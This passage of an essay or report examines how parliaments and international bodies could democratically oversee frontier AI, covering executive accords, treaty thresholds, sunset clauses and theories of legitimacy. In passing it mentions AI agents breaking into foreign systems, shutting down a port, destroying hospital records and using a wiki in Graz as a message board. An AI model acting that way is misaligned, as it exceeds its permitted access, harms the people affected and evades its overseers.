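A non-binding memorandum can still have lasting effects. If ministries spend three years building services around one developer's models, Parliament may find it too expensive to reverse the decision. Later contracts have to follow procurement law, but by then the memorandum may have given the company a strong advantage. Parliament should therefore see any memorandum that promises public data, land or a large role in public services before the government signs it.

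Agreements between governments can avoid scrutiny in the same way. Britain's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda began in 2022 as a non-binding memorandum, on which Parliament had no vote. After the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful, ministers replaced the memorandum with a treaty. In January 2024 the House of Lords voted to delay ratification until the promised safeguards were in place. The government ratified the treaty anyway, but it had to defend the details in public. The suspended US–UK technology deal was also a non-binding memorandum.

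Since 2023, American law has required the State Department to send Congress significant non-binding agreements with foreign governments as well as binding ones. The requirement does not apply to promises between the president and American companies, which have become the administration's main way of overseeing frontier AI.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government reviews frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the review period fell from 90 days in a draft to 30 in the final text after industry objections. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration then agreed on a voluntary framework with the leading companies but kept it private.

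On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details may have to stay secret, but argues that Congress needs the framework to write good laws. The signatories also feared that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

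Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with the executives that day but promised no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

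Companies can start work on voluntary commitments without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so it leaves room for Congress to act.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) treats a company as accountable only if an outside body can find out what it did, require it to justify its actions, and impose consequences. Under the accord, auditors could meet the first condition if they report to someone outside the company. But the accord gives Congress and the courts no new power to question a company or punish it for breaking its commitments. The lack of these powers is more serious because, as Rost describes it, voluntary commitments are what actually govern the most capable models.

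The incoming Democratic majorities in Congress could summon executives, demand the secret framework and require companies to publish audit findings. A new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### A testing threshold that changes overnight

Suppose the United States, Britain and Germany have joined an international AI body by treaty. Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must pass a safety test before anyone uses it, and the body's technical board can change this threshold by a two-thirds vote. One evening, after an AI agent shuts down a port, the board lowers the threshold to 10²⁵, effective at midnight. A ministry that hosts a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations must then stop using it until testers approve it.

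In the United States, the vote alone would not change domestic law. A regulator could adopt the new threshold if Congress had authorized it to. It would normally have to invite public comments first, but could skip this step for good cause. A developer could then challenge the regulation in court. Congress could also cancel it by a majority vote in both houses, though the president could veto this.

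In Britain, the result would depend on how Parliament wrote the implementing law. If the law adopted the treaty's threshold "as amended from time to time", as some British shipping rules do, the change would apply at midnight without a vote. Parliament could instead let a minister make an emergency regulation that takes effect at once but expires unless both houses approve it, often within 28 or 40 days. Ministers used this procedure for many pandemic restrictions, sometimes publishing the rules only hours before they took effect. A developer could ask a court to review the regulation, and members of Parliament could vote it down.

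Germany's case is further complicated because the EU already regulates general-purpose models. The EU itself would probably join the treaty, and the Council of national ministers would decide how the EU voted on the board. The European Parliament would have a right to be informed but no veto, so it would have less influence over this change than over a similar one under the AI Act, where it has three months to block the change.

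The Bundestag could tell Germany's minister what position to take, but the other governments could outvote Germany. A quarter of the Bundestag's members could also ask the Constitutional Court to review any German law approving the treaty, but a ruling might take months or years. If the ministry used the model only for defence, which the AI Act exempts, Germany itself would have to accept the obligation, and its approval law would matter more.

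Nobody in any of the three countries could realistically have objected before midnight, but legislators can decide in advance how long such a change may last without their consent.

### Sunset clauses, opt-outs and emergency powers

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The treaty could let an emergency threshold last for 60 days, require the board to publish its reasons and make each government notify its parliament within 72 hours. Britain's Parliament usually sits four days a week, so its 21-sitting-day procedure would take a little over five weeks and fit within the 60 days. But over the summer break it could take more than ten weeks, so Parliament would need a faster procedure for emergencies.

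Legislators do not always use sunset clauses to reconsider a power. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of the 16 permanent in 2006. But it let one of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapse in 2020. A sunset clause works better if the government has to report, before the vote, how it has used the power. When an emergency AI threshold expires, the previous one should return, so that a deadlocked parliament does not leave a country with no tests.

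An opt-out lets a state reject a new rule without leaving the organisation. Members of the World Health Organization can reject amendments to its rules on international disease outbreaks, as the United States did with a set of amendments in July 2025. Shipping treaties make opting out harder. Many technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of the member states, or members with at least half the world's merchant shipping, object in time. This is quick, but because silence counts as consent, legislators can influence the decision only if they notice the proposal.

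Opt-outs cost other countries little when a rule concerns a state's own public services. They cost more when a dangerous model could cause harm everywhere. In the earlier example of five countries with frontier developers, joint oversight halved each country's 2% annual risk of a serious accident and reduced the total from 9.6% to 4.9%. If one country opted out, the total would be

1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.98) ≈ 5.9%.

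The arrangement would still achieve almost four-fifths of the reduction, as long as developers did not move to the country that opted out. If they did, the benefit could disappear. A treaty could allow opt-outs from rules on ordinary use but not from emergency limits on frontier models. Alternatively, it could let the other members refuse untested models from a country that opts out.

Emergency powers are the fastest option and the easiest to abuse. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic had no expiry date, and Congress did not vote on it. An international board with the same freedom would be even harder for voters to restrain. Such a board should be able to pause a model or require a test in an emergency, but not to expand its own powers or demand to see the prompts a ministry has sent to a model.

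Legislators could also approve a range in advance. The treaty and each country's implementing law might let the board set the threshold anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations, for up to 60 days at a time. The overnight change would then take effect immediately, within limits that elected representatives had already debated. If the board wanted to lower the threshold to 10²⁴, it would first have to persuade the member states' legislatures.

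## Whether international oversight weakens or strengthens democracy

Even if legislatures approve a range for a testing threshold in advance, unelected officials will choose the number within it. Political theorists argued about such officials long before AI. Sceptics think citizens lose control when decisions move abroad. Defenders reply that national governments often serve their citizens badly, and that democracies already leave many decisions to judges and central bankers.

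### The argument from distance

The American political scientist Robert Dahl calculates in *On Democracy* (1998) that a meeting at which 10,000 citizens each spoke for ten minutes would last more than 200 eight-hour days. Large countries therefore elect representatives. But a member of the US House of Representatives who gave ten minutes to each of 400,000 adults in a district would need more than 20 years of eight-hour days. Each member of a 700-seat world parliament would represent about 8 million adults and would need more than 450 years.

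Larger units, however, can deal with problems that small ones can't. Dahl thinks this dilemma between participation and effectiveness is unavoidable. A town can debate whether its council should use a chatbot, but it can't restrain a frontier developer on another continent. Small size doesn't guarantee participation either. At the Vermont town meetings he describes, 19% of eligible voters attended on average and 7% spoke.

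Dahl accepts that representative democracy works for whole countries. His argument that it will not work above them runs roughly as follows:

1. An international body is democratic only if citizens can influence and control it about as well as citizens of existing democracies control their governments.
2. Formal elections are not enough for this. Candidates or parties must compete over the body's policies, citizens must follow the debate, and elected representatives must control the officials.
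3. The people who lose from a decision must also accept it, which probably requires a common identity that could take generations to develop.
4. International bodies are very unlikely to meet all these conditions.
5. They will therefore not be democratic, and bargaining among political and bureaucratic elites will settle most of their decisions.

In a 1999 chapter, *Can international organizations be democratic?*, he concludes that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy".

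His main evidence is the European Union, which had an elected parliament but, in his view, still made its crucial decisions through bargaining among elites. The Parliament has gained power since then, and the AI Act could not have passed without its approval. The second premise is harder to answer. Probably few Europeans could name the officials who would decide whether to recall a model, and no party is likely to win or lose a European election over that decision.

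The first premise sets a lower standard than it seems to. Dahl concedes that even in established democracies, citizens find it extremely difficult to control many foreign policy decisions. Frontier AI often falls under foreign and security policy, as it did when the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by private letter. An international AI board might therefore be no less democratic than a national agency that acts in secret, even if it is less democratic than a parliament debating school spending.

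### A three-way trade-off

The economist Dani Rodrik argues that a country cannot combine democracy, national sovereignty and global economic integration "simultaneously and in full". Mitchell's *The impossibility theorem that beguiles the Left* quotes this 2007 version of his argument, which is about trade. Deep integration means removing the costs of doing business across borders. Separate national rules are one of those costs, but voters in different countries want different rules. A country can therefore have any two of the three, but must give up some of the third. The table applies this argument to AI.

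| What a country keeps | What it limits | What this could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and national sovereignty | Democratic choice | The government accepts whatever terms keep foreign models available, and voters cannot change the terms without losing the models |
| Integration and democracy | National sovereignty | Several countries elect a common legislature, which writes one set of rules for all of them |
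| National sovereignty and democracy | Integration | Each country writes its own rules, and some models arrive late or never |

Rodrik prefers the last combination. *Taming globalization*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his book on the subject, explains that he objects to integration that is both very deep and lightly regulated. He does not object to ordinary trade.

The evidence for a strict trilemma between globalisation, national sovereignty and democracy is mixed. *The Political-Economy Trilemma* scores 139 countries on all three between 1975 and 2016 and tests whether more of one goes with less of the others. It found a trade-off among all three in developing countries, but only between globalisation and national sovereignty in industrialised countries. This suggests that rich democracies could integrate without a matching loss of democracy. These findings are correlations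 between broad economic and political indexes, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI treaty would do.

Palley (2020) rejects the trilemma. He argues that countries can choose the degree and type of integration, so integration has no inevitable consequences for sovereignty or democracy, and that political elites are to blame if it turns out badly. Dervis (2017) finds the trilemma useful but thinks it is less restrictive once one counts the governments above and below the nation-state.

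Both points apply to AI. States could agree on common tests for models that can break into foreign networks, while each parliament or city decides whether schools and welfare offices may use AI. The trilemma is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises one global rulebook, full national control and unrestricted choice for voters together, but it is a much weaker argument against a narrow agreement.

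### How outside constraints can help voters

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), think critics such as Dahl make three mistakes. Critics treat unrestricted sovereignty as a condition of democracy, although the power to make binding agreements is itself part of sovereignty. They compare international bodies with an idealised picture of politics at home. And they treat democracy as if it meant only participation. The three scholars argue instead:

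1. Democracy means that a people can govern itself, on reflection and over the long run. This takes elections, but also limits on special interests, protection for minorities and well-informed debate.
2. Majority voting alone often fails to provide the last three, so democracies give some decisions to courts, central banks and expert agencies.
3. International bodies can do similar work.
4. Joining one can therefore make a country more democratic on balance, even if its citizens take part in fewer decisions.

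Trade policy is their main example of limits on special interests. A protected industry gains a great deal from a tariff and lobbies hard for it, while each consumer loses only a little. In 1930 members of Congress traded favours, and American tariffs reached a record high. From 1934 Congress let the president negotiate mutual tariff cuts with other countries, which gave exporters a reason to lobby against tariffs. The World Trade Organization (WTO) later made these agreements harder to break.

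The costs and benefits of AI safety follow a similar pattern. A few developers pay for tests and delays, while the benefit of avoiding an accident is shared among everyone, with each person gaining only a little. American developers have already got their government to shorten its pre-release review. An international minimum would make it harder for any one government to give way like this, and would make developers' threats to move less effective. But it would also give developers a single body to lobby, and that body would depend on them for much of its expertise. Keohane and colleagues accept that special interests can capture international bodies too.

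Their evidence on rights is stronger. By the time they wrote, the European Court of Human Rights covered 46 countries and had issued more than 8,000 judgments since 1960. Applicants won about 80% of the cases. Among other changes, Britain had to treat gay soldiers differently, and Turkey had to change how it treated journalists it had jailed. A similar court could help people whose governments use AI to watch or punish them.

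International bodies can also violate rights. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required states to freeze the assets of suspected supporters of terrorism. A committee drew up the list of suspects in closed meetings, and those listed had no chance to answer the charges. About 450 people and organisations in Europe had their assets frozen. An AI agency that ordered cloud companies to cut off named users without a hearing would violate rights in the same way.

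Keohane and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which networks of scientists assess the research and governments approve the summaries, as an example of how international bodies can improve public debate. The UN's scientific panel on AI could similarly give a small country's parliament evidence it couldn't afford to gather, though this would help only if legislators used it.

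In *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Gartzke and Naoi (2011) argue that earlier work misjudged the danger. They argue that international bodies can harm democracies because these bodies are highly political, not because they are distant and technocratic. The United States voted against appointing the UN's AI panel even though the panel can only give advice, which supports their view.

Keohane and colleagues expect international bodies to help democracy mainly where well-functioning democracies predominate and outside groups can join the debate. They also say that an expert body that kept overriding the informed and fairly represented will of the public would be "benign technocracy, perhaps, but not democracy". A small club of democracies would meet their first condition better than the UN would, but it would exclude most of the people AI affects.

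### Who should have a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If that is right, and releasing a frontier model can affect people anywhere, then a purely national regulator leaves out most of the people who should have a say, however fair its country's elections are. For example, when OpenAI's agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board, the Austrians who ran it had no vote in California or Washington.

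Taken literally, the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a say on most questions. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until someone has made it, and that the decision depends on who takes part. He concluded that the safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. The principle also gives no obvious way to weigh the claim of a hospital patient whose records an AI agent has destroyed against that of a customer who finds a chatbot slightly less useful.

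In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that shared interests do not yet justify global democracy. Citizens of different countries, he says, do not depend on one another so much that justice between them requires a common legal order that greatly reduces state sovereignty. He wrote before AI agents were breaking into computer systems abroad. Those incidents strengthen the case for common rules on frontier models, but they hardly show that the world needs a common legislature.

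Countries could also give foreigners a say they now lack in decisions about AI without holding a world election. For example, a regulator in the United States could be required to warn foreign governments about a dangerous model, consider their evidence before approving it, and let foreign victims claim compensation.

It is hard to divide votes fairly among countries with very different populations. India, with 1.4 billion people, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000, each have one vote in the UN General Assembly, which gives a Tuvaluan about 140,000 times the weight of an Indian. If votes were proportional to population, a handful of large countries could outvote all the small ones. Dahl concludes that no system can both treat all citizens equally and protect small countries from being constantly outvoted.

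There are compromises. Germany has 96 seats in the European Parliament and Malta has 6, so a German member represents about 870,000 people and a Maltese member a little over 90,000. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed giving each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population. India would then have

√140,000 ≈ 374

times as many votes as Tuvalu. If people in each country were equally likely to vote either way, this would give every citizen roughly the same chance of changing the result.

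Every such formula rests on the assumption that governments speak for their citizens. In his lecture *The Past and Future of Democracy*, Dahl (1999) counted about 86 democracies among 192 countries. On those figures, a two-thirds majority of all states would have needed the support of at least 42 undemocratic governments. An AI body open to every state therefore gives some rulers a vote on behalf of people who never chose them, but restricting membership to democracies leaves those people without a representative.

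### The case for Global Majority countries

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They argue that a few rich countries and companies write most AI rules, which then spread to places that had little part in writing them. The EU's data-protection rules have already spread this way, because companies and governments elsewhere found it easier to copy them than to write their own.

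Wider membership can change what an international body counts as a risk. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The African Union, which has 55 members, published a strategy in July 2024 that sorts risks by what they threaten. One of its four categories is environmental and covers electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' demand for water. Another covers damage to African values, including the loss of local knowledge. People who live with pollution from mines and oil wells have good reason to ask where the metals in AI chips come from, which no one can learn by testing a finished model.

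A seat on an international AI body is of little use to a government that lacks the staff to take part. By July 2025 about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies, and Okolo and Raji find that a leading Nigerian bill lacks the technical detail to regulate AI systems properly. In Africa 37% of people use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, so many of the people affected could not easily follow an online consultation. For participation to be real, the body would have to pay for advisers, translation and meetings outside the capitals of rich countries.

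A seat for these countries, however, gives power to their governments, and citizens benefit only if they can hold those governments to account. The African Union's strategy, which drew on dozens of experts and is not binding, widens debate between countries more than within them.

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal made a related criticism of AI governance in 2022. They argued that political legitimacy requires a minimum of democracy in how a body makes decisions, as well as the results by which many people judge AI governance, such as fewer accidents or less bias. Much of global AI governance, they argued, falls short of that minimum. In a separate article, they concluded that technology companies can make AI governance more transparent and accountable but lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic.

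Their argument is a reason not to rely on voluntary accords such as the White House's, but it still allows a role for experts. Elected representatives could decide what an AI body is for and which risks it may address, then let engineers design the tests.

### A standard between consent and world democracy

If global democracy is unachievable, people need another way to judge whether an international body is acceptable. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) reject three simple standards. The consent of states is not enough, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is better, but weak states may have no real choice, and democracies often ignore foreigners' interests. The third standard, global democracy, fails because no worldwide public exists to take part in it.

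They still presume that a body is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it. They add three tests: it must not persist in serious injustice, it must bring benefits that states could not otherwise get, and its conduct must match its stated aims and procedures. These are matters of degree, so a body that does badly on one test may still deserve support if the alternative is grim and the body is able and willing to improve.

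Outsiders often lack the information to apply these tests. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want each body to justify its important decisions in public and to let outsiders challenge its goals as well as its performance. They don't think accountability alone is enough, because a body may be accountable to the wrong people. For example, the World Bank has long answered to its largest donors, but that does little to protect a village displaced by one of its projects.

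The table applies their standard to two AI bodies with very different powers.

| Test | The European Commission, under the AI Act | The World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies that respect rights consent | All 27 member governments endorsed the Act, and any of them can leave the EU | Several founders, including China and Laos, do not hold competitive national elections |
| It avoids serious injustice | Developers can challenge its fines in court | It has no known powers over individuals |
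| It brings benefits states could not get alone | It has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which Austria could hardly have done effectively by itself | It is too new to judge |
| It does what it claims to do | It has begun to enforce the Act but had announced no fines by November | It is too new to judge |
| Outsiders can get information and challenge it | It takes complaints, but at first would not say whether it had questioned the two companies | In June it had published no budget or voting rules |

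The Commission has the stronger claim, although it can do far more harm to a company or a user. A more powerful body needs to meet the tests more fully.

### Experts, citizens' assemblies and campaigners

International bodies often try to make up for the lack of elections by involving outsiders, such as experts. Expert panels supply knowledge, but voters can't dismiss them, and expertise doesn't settle how much risk a society should accept. An engineer can estimate how often a model will help an attacker, but it is a political choice whether a hospital should go without the model for that reason. Keohane and colleagues value expert bodies but say they do not want to hand decisions to unaccountable experts.

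A citizens' assembly selects ordinary people by lottery, gives them time to question experts and asks for their recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. The assembly helped politicians face a question they had avoided, but voters made the decision in a 2018 referendum, in which about two-thirds approved the change.

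Organisers tried the idea worldwide in 2021, when 100 people chosen by lottery discussed the climate crisis before that year's UN conference in Glasgow. A group of that size can reflect the world's population only roughly. If the lottery gave everyone on Earth an equal chance, about 18 of the 100 would come from India, and the chance of including even one Canadian would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

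Canadians would have little reason to feel bound by what such a group decided about their hospitals. An assembly could still usefully tell an AI oversight body which harms people in different countries fear most, provided the body had to reply in public.

Campaign groups can follow an issue for years and explain technical decisions to people who would otherwise miss them. Buchanan and Keohane rely on them to turn published information into criticism. But no one elected these groups, and those with seats tend to be the ones that can afford to attend. Critics complain that they use international bodies to win rules they could not get through a national legislature. They also lack legal powers. The groups that asked for the White House's AI framework could not compel its release, whereas a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

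All three can improve a decision, but none lets the public remove the people who made it. They work best alongside an elected body that must respond to them.

### Public approval and democratic legitimacy

An international body can be popular without being democratic. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between an institution that people believe has the right to rule and one that actually has it. Opinion surveys measure that belief, but whether it is justified depends on how the institution works.

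Surveys of national politics show that public trust and democratic control can diverge widely. Keohane and colleagues cite polls from rich democracies in which people liked and trusted courts, agencies and the military more than legislatures, yet few of those people would want soldiers to replace their parliament. Similarly, high trust in an AI agency would not show that anyone could correct its mistakes.

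Dahl reports a similar gap in 1996 surveys of long-established democracies. On average, 88% of people supported democracy, but only 32% rated their government's performance highly. He explains this gap by saying that people value political rights even when they seldom use them. Across the European Community between 1973 and 1992, only 17% said they discussed politics frequently, and 34% said they never did. When asked in surveys what democracy required, people in West Germany and the Netherlands overwhelmingly named rights and freedoms.

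Public silence about an AI treaty may not mean consent, because people who have never thought about testing thresholds may still object when they learn that no election can change those thresholds.

Survey experiments can show what makes an international body more acceptable. Researchers describe a body differently to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. In an experiment published in 2019, covering four countries in different parts of the world, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg found that both fair procedures and good results increased people's belief in the legitimacy of economic, security and climate bodies. The same may hold for AI bodies, though the importance of particular qualities varied between the three fields.

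Such experiments measure reactions to a description. Suppose 60% of people approve of an AI agency when they read that experts run it, and 70% approve when they read that elected representatives also supervise it. The ten-point difference shows that people care about supervision, but not that the representatives would supervise the agency well. A false description would have had the same effect. Participants also give up nothing, whereas real users might lose a model they rely on.

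A government planning an AI treaty should still pay attention to public opinion, because an international body that voters distrust will struggle to survive a change of government. But a favourable poll can't replace parliamentary approval, and approval in one country can't authorise rules for another.

### Control today and the power to reverse a decision

Much of the disagreement depends on how much control voters have now. For public services, national control can work well. A Dutch court stopped the SyRI welfare system, and the Dutch parliament could have done so too. Moving such decisions to an international body would take meaningful control away from Dutch citizens.

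Control over frontier models is much less even. American voters can elect a Congress with the power to regulate most of the leading developers, but Canadians and Kenyans can't, so they would give up little by accepting joint rules and might gain some influence. Dahl's argument is therefore strongest for the United States and weakest for countries that import their AI. China has no competitive national elections through which its citizens could control its developers, so its government would lose more than they would if power moved abroad.

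Hosting a model at home only partly narrows this gap. Singh and Sengupta warn that a model that starts under national control may gradually acquire foreign dependencies through updates and links to outside services. A parliament that approved the original version might then be supervising a quite different system.

The other disagreement is about whether voters could undo an international decision. Keohane and colleagues think they usually can, because international bodies depend on states for money and enforcement, and states can refuse to comply or withdraw. In 1991 a trade panel ruled against an American law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing. After public protests, the ruling never took effect, and a 1998 decision on sea turtles left more room for environmental rules. This is encouraging, but the public cares about dolphins and would be unlikely to protest a change to the way laboratories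 measure a model's hacking ability.

Withdrawal is slower and blunter than repealing a law. Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016 and left in January 2020. A country that leaves an AI body also loses its vote on rules that its companies may still have to follow abroad. The right to leave provides less protection as membership becomes more valuable. If membership brings access to chips, as it would under Belfield's plan, most voters may be unwilling to lose that access by leaving. Buchanan and Keohane make the same point about the WTO, which weak states have little choice but to join.

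Voting procedures can make a decision easier to reverse. Suppose nine countries need six votes to adopt a safety rule and six to repeal it. If voters in four of the countries turn against the rule and elect governments that oppose it, the rule stays in force. If the rule instead expired after three years unless six countries voted to renew it, those four governments could end it by refusing to renew.
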